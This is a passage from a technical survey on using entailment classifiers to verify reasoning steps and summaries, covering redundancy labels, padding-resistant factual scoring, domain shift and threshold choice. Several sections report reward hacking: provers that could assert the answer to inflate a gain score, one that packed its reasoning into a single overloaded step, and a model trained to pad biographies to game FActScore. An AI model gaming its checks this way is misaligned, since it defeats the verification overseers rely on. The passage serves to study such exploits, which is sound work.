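The gain is too noisy to judge single steps. A verifier that required a positive gain at every step would accept only 72.7 percent of the human-written chains, along with 35 to 39 percent of the padded ones. Measuring the gain over two steps at a time raises these figures to 88 and about 70 percent. One likely reason for the noise is that some steps help only once a later step uses them.

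A prover could also exploit this measure, because ReCEval calculates the gain towards whatever answer the chain gives, right or wrong. A step that just asserts the answer might raise its probability from 0.40 to 0.99, for a gain of 0.91, more than the legitimate step above. Such an overloaded step can look like the most informative one in the chain, and only ReCEval's correctness score, which relies on an entailment classifier, can catch it.

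Each score slightly improved a weak language model's accuracy, and using both improved it a little more. The researchers had the model write 20 solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems and used ReCEval to pick one. Picking by informativeness gave 18.7 percent correct answers, picking by correctness 19.6 percent, and using both 20.5 percent, compared with 17.3 percent when the model wrote a single solution by always choosing the likeliest next word.

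### Redundancy labels and long reasoning

Another remedy gives redundancy its own label. In *ChainPrune* (2026), a language model labels each step as valid, faulty, an ineffective attempt at correction, or redundant. A valid step must be sound and contribute meaningfully to the solution. A redundant one repeats earlier reasoning, adds no useful content or elaborates needlessly. The model is shown at most three steps before and three after the one it judges, so it could miss a repetition of something ten steps earlier. *CoTJudger* (2026) instead looks for pairs in which a later step only restates or pads an earlier one. Under its instructions, a step can count as repeating only one earlier step, so a sentence that merely joins two earlier conclusions may not be flagged. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) has a separate category for steps that repeat information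 already in the problem, as the repeated premise does in the ferry example.

These labels don't all mean the same thing. *ATTNPO* (2026) usually counts a second check of correct reasoning as redundant, unless the check finds an error or adds an essential justification. It also counts erroneous steps as redundant if they make no progress. A prover trained on this label alone could not distinguish its mistakes from its unnecessary steps.

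Trained detectors avoid asking a language model about every step. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses a small model that compares the meanings of steps and ends the reasoning when new steps add nothing. GPT-4o-mini supplied additional training examples by rewriting useful steps into redundant ones. The detector shortened the reasoning by 28 percent and raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average. Without this training, the same model shortened the reasoning by 42 percent but lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, so similarity in meaning alone is a poor sign of redundancy. A step that differs from an earlier one by only a number or a "not" can be very similar to it and still matter.

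How much of current models' reasoning is redundant depends on the definition. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut correct solutions short after each step, forced the model to answer, and noted the earliest point at which the answer was right. For four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, 61 to 93 percent of the steps came after that point. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step was enough for at least half of the solutions. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same shortened text, the share of steps after the earliest correct answer fell to between 31 and 60 percent.

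These figures do not show that the later steps were logically trivial. If a model can answer from the question alone, nearly its whole solution counts as redundant, even if a written proof needs every step. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) separates the text before the first correct answer from the text after it, which at least distinguishes a roundabout derivation from a failure to stop. A step verifier, though, has to test whether the proof still works without the step, and a model's ability to guess the answer doesn't show that.

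Zhai and colleagues also prove, within their mathematical model, that a reward for correct answers that ignores length gives a prover no reason to stop at any finite point. To fix this, they subtract a penalty proportional to the number of steps. Such a penalty can backfire. Cheng and colleagues used a calculation that happened to penalize solutions with more steps, and their prover learned to put everything into a single enormous step. This removed the padding, but an overloaded step is the hardest kind to check.

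### Filtering out repeated claims

Evaluations of factual accuracy ran into the same problem. A program splits a text into short claims and calculates factual precision, the share of those claims that a reliable source supports. Padding the text with trivial true claims can therefore raise its score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Core* that a biography repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would score 100 percent.

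To show that a model could learn this, they trained Mistral-7B on examples of two kinds of empty biography, one full of obvious statements and the other repeating easy facts. The table gives its scores on FActScore, a widely used measure of factual precision, with and without their filter, Core:

| Biographies from Mistral-7B | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
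| Trained to state the obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Trained to repeat | 78.0% | 21.9% |

Core selects which claims count. An entailment classifier compares them in pairs, and if either claim entails the other, Core keeps at most one of the two. Among the selections that this allows, it chooses the one with the highest total weight, where

weight of claim c = −log P(c | statements that are true of almost any subject).

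Core gives a claim less weight the more probable it is given a set of obvious statements, which for biographies include "this person exists" and "this person breathes". A claim with a probability of 0.95 given these statements has a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.02 has a weight of 3.9. Another model estimates the probabilities. Core also drops claims that the obvious statements entail.

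In a harder test, Jiang and colleagues changed about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies into false ones and then added empty sentences. With enough empty sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but never with Core. The filter matters much less on text that nobody has tried to inflate. *DnDScore* (2024) applied the filter to several ways of splitting texts into claims, and the scores changed by less than two percent in all but one case, where the score dropped by almost four percent.

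Core depends on the classifiers whose weaknesses it is meant to offset, as its developers acknowledge. They found that three entailment classifiers gave nearly identical results, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. This is only mildly reassuring, because all three were trained on MultiNLI, among other data, and could have learned the same shortcuts from it. The comparison also used ordinary text, not text from a model that had learned to pass the filter.

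The pairwise comparison could also be applied to proofs. Comparing a conclusion with one premise at a time is a bad test of validity, but it can detect steps that only repeat a premise. "Harry is red" scored high only with both premises together, which suggests a real inference, while a paraphrased premise would score high from one premise alone. The classifier's errors would then lead it to reject good steps. A classifier that has learned that steel is a metal would treat "A paperclip is made of metal" as entailed by "A paperclip is made of steel" and discard it as a repetition. One that relies on shared words could treat "The judge called the lawyer" as a repetition of "The lawyer called the judge", although the relation is reversed.

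## From crowd-written sentences to machine-written scientific steps

Jiang and colleagues compared their three classifiers on biographies, which resemble MultiNLI's prose. When a prover writes about chemistry or medicine, its text differs much more from the training data of a classifier trained on MultiNLI. Researchers use the term domain shift for this difference between a classifier's training text and the text it judges. Domain shift increases the number of mistakes, and it can also make a carefully chosen threshold unsuitable even when the classifier is as good as before.

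### How the texts differ

For *SciNLI*, Sadat and Caragea (2022) collected 107,412 sentence pairs from research papers on language technology and compared them with older datasets. The table adds MedNLI, a set of pairs based on hospital notes, which Romanov and Shivade (2018) introduced in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*.

| Dataset | Source of premises | Words per premise | Words per conclusion | Conclusion words also in the premise | Premises that are full sentences |
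|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions | 14 | 8 | 53% | 74% |
| MultiNLI | Ten kinds of general English | 22 | – | – | 91% |
| MedNLI | Hospital notes | 20 | 6 | – | – |
| SciNLI | Research papers | 27 | 26 | 30% | 97% |

A conclusion in SciNLI is three times as long as one in SNLI and shares fewer words with its premise, so shared words help a classifier less. Hospital notes are short but cryptic, as in the MedNLI premise "On weaning to 6LNC, his O2 decreased to 81-82%".

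Language models write differently from both researchers and doctors. They tend to write complete, fluent sentences, and would probably spell out that the patient's oxygen saturation fell to 81 or 82 percent after the oxygen flow was reduced to six litres a minute. They also tend to reuse their own phrases and repeat the terms of the question. This repetition increases word overlap, which raises entailment scores. Hedges such as "may" and "suggests" probably lower them.

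### Where one scientific step leaves the training data

This invented step is valid:

- Premise 1: A solution is hypotonic to red blood cells if its osmolarity is below 280 mOsm/L.
- Premise 2: Solution S contains 0.10 mol/L NaCl, which separates completely into two ions, and no other solute.
- Conclusion: Solution S is hypotonic to red blood cells.

Osmolarity is the concentration of dissolved particles, so S has 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 osmoles per litre, or 200 mOsm/L, which is below 280. With 0.15 mol/L of NaCl, the result would be 300 mOsm/L and the conclusion would no longer follow.

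| Part of the step | What a judge needs | What SNLI and MultiNLI offer |
|---|---|---|
| "osmolarity", "hypotonic" | The meaning of the terms | Captions and travel guides rarely use such words |
| "NaCl", "S" | Reading a symbol as the name of a substance or sample | MultiNLI's builders removed mathematical formulae |
| "0.10 mol/L", "280 mOsm/L" | Doubling, converting units and comparing | Few pairs whose label depends on a calculation |
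| "if its osmolarity is below" | Applying a general rule to one case | Only 77 downward inferences in MultiNLI's training set |
| "is hypotonic to red blood cells" | Nothing, since the phrase is the same in both places | A strong association between shared words and entailment |

Only the last row contains a cue familiar to the classifier, and the cue is the same for 0.10 and 0.15 mol/L. Romanov and Shivade found this weakness in the networks they tested on MedNLI. A doctor can tell from "WBC 12, Hct 41" that the white blood cell count is slightly elevated, but the networks predicted a contradiction. Romanov and Shivade report that such inferences are very hard to learn unless the same number appears several times in the training data.

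### What happens when classifiers change domain

Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018), in *SCITAIL*, turned school science questions and their correct answers into statements, then searched the web for sentences that might support them. Crowd workers decided which sentences did. Because the search matched words, even the unhelpful sentences look relevant. Always answering "neutral" gives 60.3 percent accuracy on the test set. Two neural networks trained on the dataset reached 72.3 and 70.6 percent, and a tiny model that only measured overlapping words and word sequences also reached 70.6 percent. Training on SNLI, which is about 20 times as large, did not improve accuracy.

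The better of the two networks labeled "Precipitation commonly occurs along a cold front" as entailed by "If the conditions are not cold enough, the precipitation will be rain". A step verifier would face harder cases than these, because Khot and colleagues left out sentences that gave only partial support, and plausible invalid steps often have partial support.

Romanov and Shivade measured how much accuracy drops under domain shift. Following a procedure modelled on SNLI's, clinicians wrote one true, one possibly true and one false statement about each of 4,683 sentences from patients' medical histories. Three neural networks trained on these sentence-statement pairs classified 70 to 74 percent of the test pairs correctly. The same networks trained only on SNLI, or on one of five MultiNLI genres, got 44 to 52 percent right, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

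Those networks predate BERT, and newer models lose less. Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025), in *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, took classifiers trained on SciNLI and tested them on sentence pairs from psychology, engineering and public health. The table compares the macro-F1 scores on these pairs with those Sadat and Caragea reported on language-technology papers. SciBERT is a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers.

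| Classifier trained on SciNLI | Language-technology papers | Three other fields |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa | 78.1 | 75.4 |
| SciBERT | 77.5 | 76.3 |

The two test sets may differ in difficulty, but SciBERT's performance seems to drop little from one science to another. The review *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) likewise reports a drop of only about 2 percent for RoBERTa when the subdomain changes, though it concludes that models still perform well below people across diverse specialised fields.

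These scores are weak evidence about validity because of how SciNLI was labelled. Sadat and Caragea took neighbouring sentences from papers, labelled each pair by the phrase that linked them, then deleted the phrase. "Therefore" signals the reasoning class, and "In particular" signals entailment. But a sentence that begins with "In particular" is often more specific than the one before it, so any entailment runs from the second sentence to the first, the reverse of what a proof needs. "Therefore" shows only that a researcher presented the second sentence as a conclusion. People checked the test labels, but against these same broad definitions. Sadat and Caragea also removed pairs with many mathematical terms from the test set, so it doesn't cover steps like the one about solution S.

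### Tests on text that language models wrote

*Faithful by Design* (2026) scored summaries of clinical trials against the trial records, using entailment scores from 0 to 1. The average was 0.16 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject most of the summaries. The low scores could mean that the summaries were bad or that the classifier failed to recognise support. On 51 summaries that people also rated, the scores correlated only weakly (0.30) with the faithfulness ratings, which suggests that the classifier was at least partly responsible for the low scores. The correlation was weakest for unsupported claims, the error that matters most to a step verifier.

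*Evaluating Large Language Models on Historical Health Crisis Knowledge in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) used a classifier to compare 400 sentences written by language models with a reference text. The classifier labelled 5.8 percent as entailed by the text, 32.8 percent as contradictions and 61.5 percent as neutral. The study attributes the many neutral labels to the models' hedged style, but classifier errors could produce the same pattern, and this study has no human labels to show which explanation is right.

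Classifiers also wrongly accept some machine-written conclusions. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), one premise was that a man anticipated cold weather on his trip, and the classifier gave high scores to statements that presented the expected event as real. The texts were everyday ones, but scientific writing contains many predictions and hypotheses that could lead to the same mistake.

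### Why a threshold fails on new material

The fall in precision when fewer steps are valid can be written as a formula. With v for the share of valid steps, r for recall and f for the false acceptance rate,

precision = r × v / (r × v + f × (1 − v)).

Suppose a verifier accepts 88 percent of valid steps and 16 percent of invalid ones. If 800 of 1,000 steps are valid, it accepts 704 valid steps and 32 invalid ones, for a precision of 96 percent. If only 250 are valid, it accepts 220 valid steps and 120 invalid ones, for a precision of 65 percent. To reach 96 percent on the second set with the same recall, it would need a false acceptance rate of about 1.3 percent, a twelfth of the original.

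In RDTE, 27 percent of the arguments were sufficient, which suggests that shares as low as 25 percent occur. In SciTail, only 16.6 percent of the retrieved sentences gave sufficient support, even among questions that a single sentence could answer. At that share, the same verifier's precision would be 52 percent.

The best threshold therefore changes with the share of valid steps. In this example, the rates above belong to a threshold of 0.5, and raising it to 0.9 lowers recall to 60 percent and false acceptances to 4 percent:

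| Threshold | Precision, 80% valid | F0.5, 80% valid | Precision, 25% valid | F0.5, 25% valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 0.94 | 65% | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 0.87 | 83% | 0.77 |

A developer who tuned the classifier's threshold on the first set would choose 0.5, which is the worse choice for the same classifier on the second set.

The classifier's scores also depend on the share of entailments in its training data, which is about a third in SNLI and MultiNLI. The odds of entailment therefore start at 1 to 2. A well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence in the pair has multiplied the odds by 18. The same evidence would give odds of 72 to 1, or 99 percent, if 80 percent of the steps being checked were valid, and 6 to 1, or 86 percent, if only 25 percent were. Anyone who knows the share of valid steps can correct for this, but only if the evidence is as reliable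 for those steps as for the training pairs.

Domain shift often breaks that condition. With only two labels, a raw entailment score that exceeds the other by 3 gives a softmax probability of 0.95. Suppose unfamiliar terms cut a valid step's lead from 3 to 2, lowering its probability to 0.88, while shared technical words raise an invalid step's lead from 1.5 to 2.5, raising its probability from 0.82 to 0.92. A threshold of 0.9 now rejects the valid step and accepts the invalid one, and no other threshold can separate them correctly.

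A recent experiment shows how badly tuning can go wrong. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, used a DeBERTa classifier, without further training, on scientific and clinical claims. The classifier compared each claim with five retrieved sentences, one at a time. The researchers added up the entailment scores and the contradiction scores, weighted by each sentence's relevance, and calculated

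support = total entailment / (total entailment + total contradiction).

They left out the neutral scores so that four irrelevant sentences could not outweigh one relevant sentence. A threshold of 0.52 worked best on 166 development claims, all either supported or contradicted, with an F1 score of 0.72. In the final set of 2,035 claims, half lacked enough evidence for a verdict, and the classifier's macro-F1 was 0.32. Qwen3 8B, a small language model that read the same sentences together, scored 0.79.

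This rule allows the verdict "not enough evidence" only if support is between 0.48 and 0.52. If five equally relevant sentences each score 0.03 for entailment, 0.01 for contradiction and 0.96 for neutral, support is 0.75 and the claim passes. A classifier that never gave the third verdict could not score above 0.54, even if it judged every supported and contradicted claim correctly. The low score is therefore due to the rule as well as the unfamiliar domain. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues also tried accepting a verdict only when both models agreed, which lowered Qwen3's score to 0.74 because the classifier often overruled correct answers.

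### Training on the target domain

The most direct remedy is to train the classifier on examples from its new domain. On MedNLI, this raised accuracy from about 50 to over 70 percent. Training first on general sentence pairs added at most 2.4 points, and word vectors learned partly from hospital notes added up to 3.1. *Surf at MEDIQA 2019* (2019) found that BioBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical text, did best on MedNLI when trained on SNLI, then MultiNLI, then MedNLI.

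The classifier also learns its labellers' standard for entailment. Romanov and Shivade told clinicians to use their medical knowledge, and in one MedNLI pair, a note that a woman could not speak but seemed to comprehend well is labelled as entailing "Patient had aphasia." Aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, is a reasonable guess, but a breathing tube could also explain why she couldn't speak. A verifier trained on such pairs would learn to infer diagnoses that the text doesn't establish. As in SNLI, the wording of the conclusions also hints at the labels, and a classifier that saw only the conclusions reached an F1 score of 61.9.

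### Pairs written by a language model

For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write new training pairs and people label them. They first trained a RoBERTa classifier on MultiNLI and picked out the quarter of the examples on which its confidence had varied most during training. They grouped each of these with four similar examples that had the same label, and GPT-3 wrote new pairs in the same pattern. For instance, a MultiNLI pair about parts that are 5 percent likely to be free of defects led to one in which 1 percent of the seats were vacant and 99 percent were occupied. The researchers kept the half of the new pairs that seemed most likely to be difficult for the classifier. Two crowd workers then labelled each pair and could revise or discard it, which left 107,885 pairs.

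RoBERTa did better on all eight outside tests after training on WANLI than after training on MultiNLI, which is four times as large. Four of the results, in percent correct, were:

| Test | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on WANLI |
|---|---|---|
| HANS (misleading word overlap) | 78.1 | 89.3 |
| Adversarial NLI (pairs that people wrote to fool classifiers) | 32.4 | 41.1 |
| BIG-Bench (four small entailment tests) | 64.7 | 85.2 |
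| FEVER-NLI (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 68.3 | 70.1 |

If both versions accept every entailed pair in HANS, the share of non-entailed pairs they accept falls from 44 to 21 percent. Adding the older MultiNLI data back to the training set lowered the HANS score to 82.0. However, none of the eight tests consists of research text, and the gain is small on FEVER-NLI, the test closest to checking a factual claim.

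WANLI contains fewer of the known clues to the correct label, but it has some of its own. A classifier that saw only the conclusions scored 41.6 percent on WANLI and 49.6 percent on an equally large part of MultiNLI, while random guessing gives 33 percent. Words such as "second" and "was" predict a label in WANLI despite having no obvious connection to it, probably because GPT-3 saw different prompts for different labels. GPT-3 was also bad at imitating contradictions, which make up only 15 percent of WANLI's pairs.

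Other errors come from the people who labelled the pairs. One pair labelled as entailment has the premise "She stepped on the brake and the car came to a stop" and the hypothesis that she stepped on the brake to stop the car, although she may have hit it by accident. When two workers disagreed on the label for a pair that neither had revised, Liu and colleagues picked one of their labels at random.

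### Labels from a larger model

A larger model can label examples from a new domain more cheaply than clinicians can, and Weir and colleagues' small classifier became more precise when trained on GPT-4's labels. But larger models make odd mistakes on technical text. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models on whether each of 180 sentences from mathematical writing entailed itself, and one model labeled "We do not include any guiding examples" as "neutral."

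The instructions given to the larger model can cause a more systematic error. Weir and colleagues' rules for science questions penalise false premises, so none of the arguments for wrong answers in their hand-labelled science set counts as sufficient. GPT-4 labelled the training arguments by the same rules, so the small classifier could have learned to reject false conclusions instead of invalid inferences. The rules for the Wikipedia questions ignore whether the premises are true, and some arguments for wrong answers pass under them. Those labels are probably better training data for a verifier that has to judge only validity.

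## What summarization research found when it used entailment classifiers

Summarization researchers have used entailment classifiers to check machine-written summaries for years, and one group has trained a summarization model to score well on such a classifier. Each sentence of a summary is like the conclusion of a reasoning step, with the article as its premises. The article must support everything in the summary, so a neutral sentence fails, as it would in a proof.

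An article is a much longer premise than a photo caption, averaging 33 sentences in one common test set. A summary doesn't have to derive anything new, so a sentence copied from the article can be a good summary sentence, though copying a premise would be a trivial step in a proof. Checking a summary is therefore closer to testing whether a reasoning step is grounded than whether it is valid, and a classifier that checks summaries well may still be unable to combine premises.

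### Ranking summaries with off-the-shelf classifiers

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers check 100 news summaries from each of three systems. The workers found errors in 8 percent of one system's summaries and in 25 and 26 percent of the other two systems' summaries. Some errors joined a subject and an object from different parts of a sentence. One system, summarizing a report that a duchess was soon to give birth and make Prince George an older brother, generated the claim that Prince George was due to give birth.

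The researchers then tested whether a classifier could pick a better summary from several candidates. They scored a summary S with sentences s₁ to sₙ by finding the article sentence d that best supports each one and averaging the results:

score(S) = (1/n) × Σⱼ max_d P(entailment | d, sⱼ).

For 107 articles, the five candidates included at least one correct and one incorrect summary, so a perfect ranking would always have put a correct one first. In a simpler test, the classifiers scored 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, against the same article sentence. Lower figures are better in the last two columns:

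| Ranking by | Training data | Accuracy on that kind of data | Incorrect summary ranked first | Incorrect sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summarizer itself | – | – | 42.1% | – |
| Chance | – | – | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 86.4% | 51.4% | 42.6% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | MultiNLI | 73.7% | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 88.5% | 39.3% | 32.4% |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 70.3% | 38.3% | 41.3% |
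| BERT | MultiNLI | 83.6% | 28.0% | 35.9% |

People preferred the incorrect sentence in 16.1 percent of the pairs. Only BERT clearly improved on the summarizer's own order, and even then about two-thirds of the errors remained. Accuracy on inference data poorly predicted how well a classifier ranked summaries. InferSent was the least accurate of the three MultiNLI classifiers but ranked summaries better than the shortcut-stacked encoders.

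Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to choose one of 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29 percent, because ESIM's choices replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones but 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones. The increase could be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The team didn't have its BERT classifier for this test.

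One failure fits the overlap shortcut, since every word of the false summary sentence appears in the article. The article said that a home built for a former Australian prime minister and his wife had been opened for inspection a day after his death. The summary sentence claimed that the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing, and all five classifiers gave it an entailment probability of at least 96 percent. BERT ranked the correct alternative higher, at 99 percent, but a filter with a 90 percent threshold would have accepted both.

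*Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) repeated the ranking test with a model that checks each grammatical relation in a sentence separately, such as who was due to give birth. This model did better than the sentence-level classifiers, whose ranking performance again varied widely and had little connection to their accuracy on MultiNLI.

### Training on artificial errors

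Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier called FactCC specifically to check summaries. A program generated about a million training examples by altering single sentences from news articles. It made correct examples by translating a sentence into another language and back, and incorrect ones, roughly half the total, by swapping names, numbers or pronouns or by adding or removing a "not". FactCC, a version of BERT, compares each summary sentence with the whole article.

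The researchers labelled 503 sentences from real summarizers by hand because crowd workers disagreed too often. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of consistent sentences accepted and the share of inconsistent ones rejected. A classifier that always gives the same verdict scores 50 percent on this measure. FactCC scored 74.2 percent, while BERT trained on MultiNLI scored only 51.5 percent.

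That comparison somewhat overstates FactCC's advantage. Kryściński and colleagues removed the neutral examples from MultiNLI before training the baseline, so its training data had no conclusions that the premise neither supported nor contradicted. In a later study, a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI, with a threshold tuned for the task, scored 61.3 percent on the same test set. In that study, FactCC scored 75.9 percent on this set but only 58 to 63 percent on five other collections of summaries.

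This is probably because FactCC was trained on errors generated by rules, which produce only the kinds of mistake their designers thought of. Most of the errors it missed violated common sense in ways that Kryściński and colleagues found hard to write as rules. The automatically altered steps used to train NLProofS's verifier have the same limitation.

### Splitting the article into sentences

The later study was by Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, who suspected that classifiers trained on single sentences failed because they were given whole articles. In their example, a classifier that compared an entire article with an entire summary gave a 0.91 probability of entailment, although the last summary sentence was unsupported. Comparing the sentences in pairs exposed the problem:

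| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the bottom row, which gives 0.67. The same formula had worked poorly in 2019, and better classifiers account for much of the difference. With this formula, decomposable attention trained on SNLI still reached a balanced accuracy of only 56.9 percent on six collections of summaries, while the best transformer reached 72.1 percent. A second version, which replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column, reached 74.4 percent.

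Laban and colleagues also varied how finely they split the texts. The table gives balanced accuracy for the simpler version with two classifiers, one trained on MultiNLI alone and the other on both MultiNLI and VitaminC. VitaminC is a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions, in which a small edit to the evidence often reverses the label.

| Article split into | Summary split into | MultiNLI | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
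|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | Not split | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Not split | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Single sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting improved the classifier trained only on MultiNLI by about 15 points, and with the trained layer that classifier reached 73.5 percent. Splitting made almost no difference for the other classifier, so better training data had largely solved the same problem. A validity check can't use splitting because it needs all the premises at once.

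Other researchers have confirmed that long premises cause problems for entailment classifiers. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) found that a MultiNLI-trained model ranked sentence pairs reasonably well but not whole summaries. *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024) reports that scores rise with the length of the premise and with the number of word pairs it shares with the summary. A prover that cites many premises might therefore get its steps accepted just because the input is longer.

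*Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* (2022) tried the trained layer on summaries of customer reviews and found that its scores fell in a narrow range and sometimes seemed arbitrary. The simpler version had neither problem, so the researchers used that. They also found that the classifier rarely labeled a statement X as entailing "The reviewers said X", so they rephrased summary sentences as plain claims before scoring them.

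### Larger classifiers and broader tests

*TRUE* (2022) compared 12 automatic measures on 11 collections of texts that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. The texts included summaries, dialogue, paraphrases and claims checked against Wikipedia. The study evaluated each measure by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a consistent text higher than an inconsistent one. Random scores give an AUC of 50 percent.

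A T5 classifier with 11 billion parameters, trained on Adversarial NLI, read the whole source at once and averaged 81.5 percent on nine of the collections. The simpler version of SummaC averaged 81.4 percent. Q², which generates questions from a text and checks whether the source gives the same answers, averaged 80.7 percent. Averaging the scores of the three methods raised the figure to 86.0 percent, so their mistakes differed to some extent. A T5 classifier with 770 million parameters averaged 76.8 percent.

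The large classifiers were also less easily misled by shared words. The PAWS dataset consists of sentence pairs that use nearly the same words but often differ in meaning. Counting shared words gave an AUC of 51.1 percent there, about the same as chance, while the 11-billion-parameter classifier scored 86.4 percent. All three leading measures got worse when the source exceeded 200 words.

Errors in the human labels limit what these comparisons can show. The researchers found 35 faulty labels in 80 examples that all three leading measures got wrong, against 10 in 100 examples drawn at random. The measures also missed small errors in otherwise correct texts, such as a sentence that credited the right man with coining a word but wrongly called the word French. The researchers suggest taking the lowest score instead of the average, though this also rejects more good texts.

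AlignScore, from 2023, broadened the training data. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), its RoBERTa model was trained on seven tasks, including inference, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification. AlignScore divides the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or word fragments), compares each sentence of the text being checked with every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages those scores. A chunk this long usually holds several sentences, so the model can combine facts that appear close together in the source.

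*MiniCheck* (2024) trained a small model to combine facts. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when taken together. For example, if the fact was that lorries can't use a certain bridge, the pair might be "The bridge is closed to vehicles over three tonnes" and "Lorries weigh more than three tonnes." GPT-4 then wrote one document containing all the sentences and others that each left one out. A separate check discarded any document with a missing sentence if its remaining facts still supported the claim.

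MiniCheck's training data uses premise ablation, which removes the sentences that support a claim, with a check that the remaining text doesn't still support it. The same claim appears with a document that supports it and one that doesn't, so the claim's wording alone predicts little. The developers used only 14,000 such examples, plus 21,000 difficult pairs from Adversarial NLI. They report that their 770-million-parameter model beat earlier specialised checkers by 4 to 10 points on a benchmark of ten collections and matched GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost.

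The matching score does not show that it can verify reasoning steps, because its developers assume that one document is enough to support a claim and that each sentence can be judged without the ones before it. In a proof, a conclusion may depend on facts from several places, and an earlier step often determines what "it" or "this value" refers to.

### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

By late 2025, a seven-billion-parameter successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, was the standard choice. *PrefixNLI* (2025) calls it the state of the art, uses it to check each summary sentence against the entire article, and scores the summary by the share of its sentences that pass. Researchers therefore no longer need to split the article, only the summary.

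General language models given written instructions also check summaries this way. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) found that a language model used as a judge agreed with people at least as well as three of the best older measures, including FactCC. It also cites earlier findings that most automatic measures correlate poorly with human judgements of errors. *MaxIM* (2026) prompts GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3.0 Flash to sort single claims into SNLI's three categories.

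No single checker has proved sufficient for judging factual consistency. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) describes training summarizers on several measures at once instead of relying on one. Researchers who use a checker as a reward now often evaluate the result with other checkers not used in training.

### Training a summarizer on the classifier's verdict

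Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained a summarizer with an entailment classifier as the reward. They used XSum, a set of about 200,000 BBC news articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the text to summarize. Opening sentences often contain details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and earlier work had found that the articles supported only about a fifth of these summaries. A model trained to imitate them therefore learns to add unsupported details.

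The researchers first trained T5 models in this ordinary way. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using the 11-billion-parameter classifier from *TRUE* as the reward. With x for the article and y for the generated summary, the total reward for a summary is

reward = (1 − α) × log P(entailment | x, y) + α × Σₙ log(π_start(yₙ) / π_trained(yₙ)).

The classifier judges only the finished summary. The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model. For each token yₙ, it compares the probability that the starting model would have given the token, π_start, with the probability that the model in training gives it, π_trained. The sum of these comparisons is negative on average and falls further as the two models diverge. It estimates the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The setting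 α determines the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a change in wording raises the classifier's probability of entailment from 0.5 to 0.9. The logarithm rises by 0.59, which adds 0.53 to the reward at α = 0.1. If the change requires the model to double the probability of certain tokens, each of them subtracts 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07, so the change raises the total reward if it affects at most seven tokens. At α = 0.2, the gain is 0.47 and each token subtracts 0.14, so the limit is three tokens.

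The table compares four kinds of training for the largest summarizer, which also had 11 billion parameters. "Filtered" means ordinary training on only the XSum summaries that the classifier labeled as entailed. The weaker penalty is α = 0.1 and the stronger one is α = 0.2.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Filtered | Stronger penalty | Weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the classifier | 63.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
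| Q² score | 41.1 | 43.0 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
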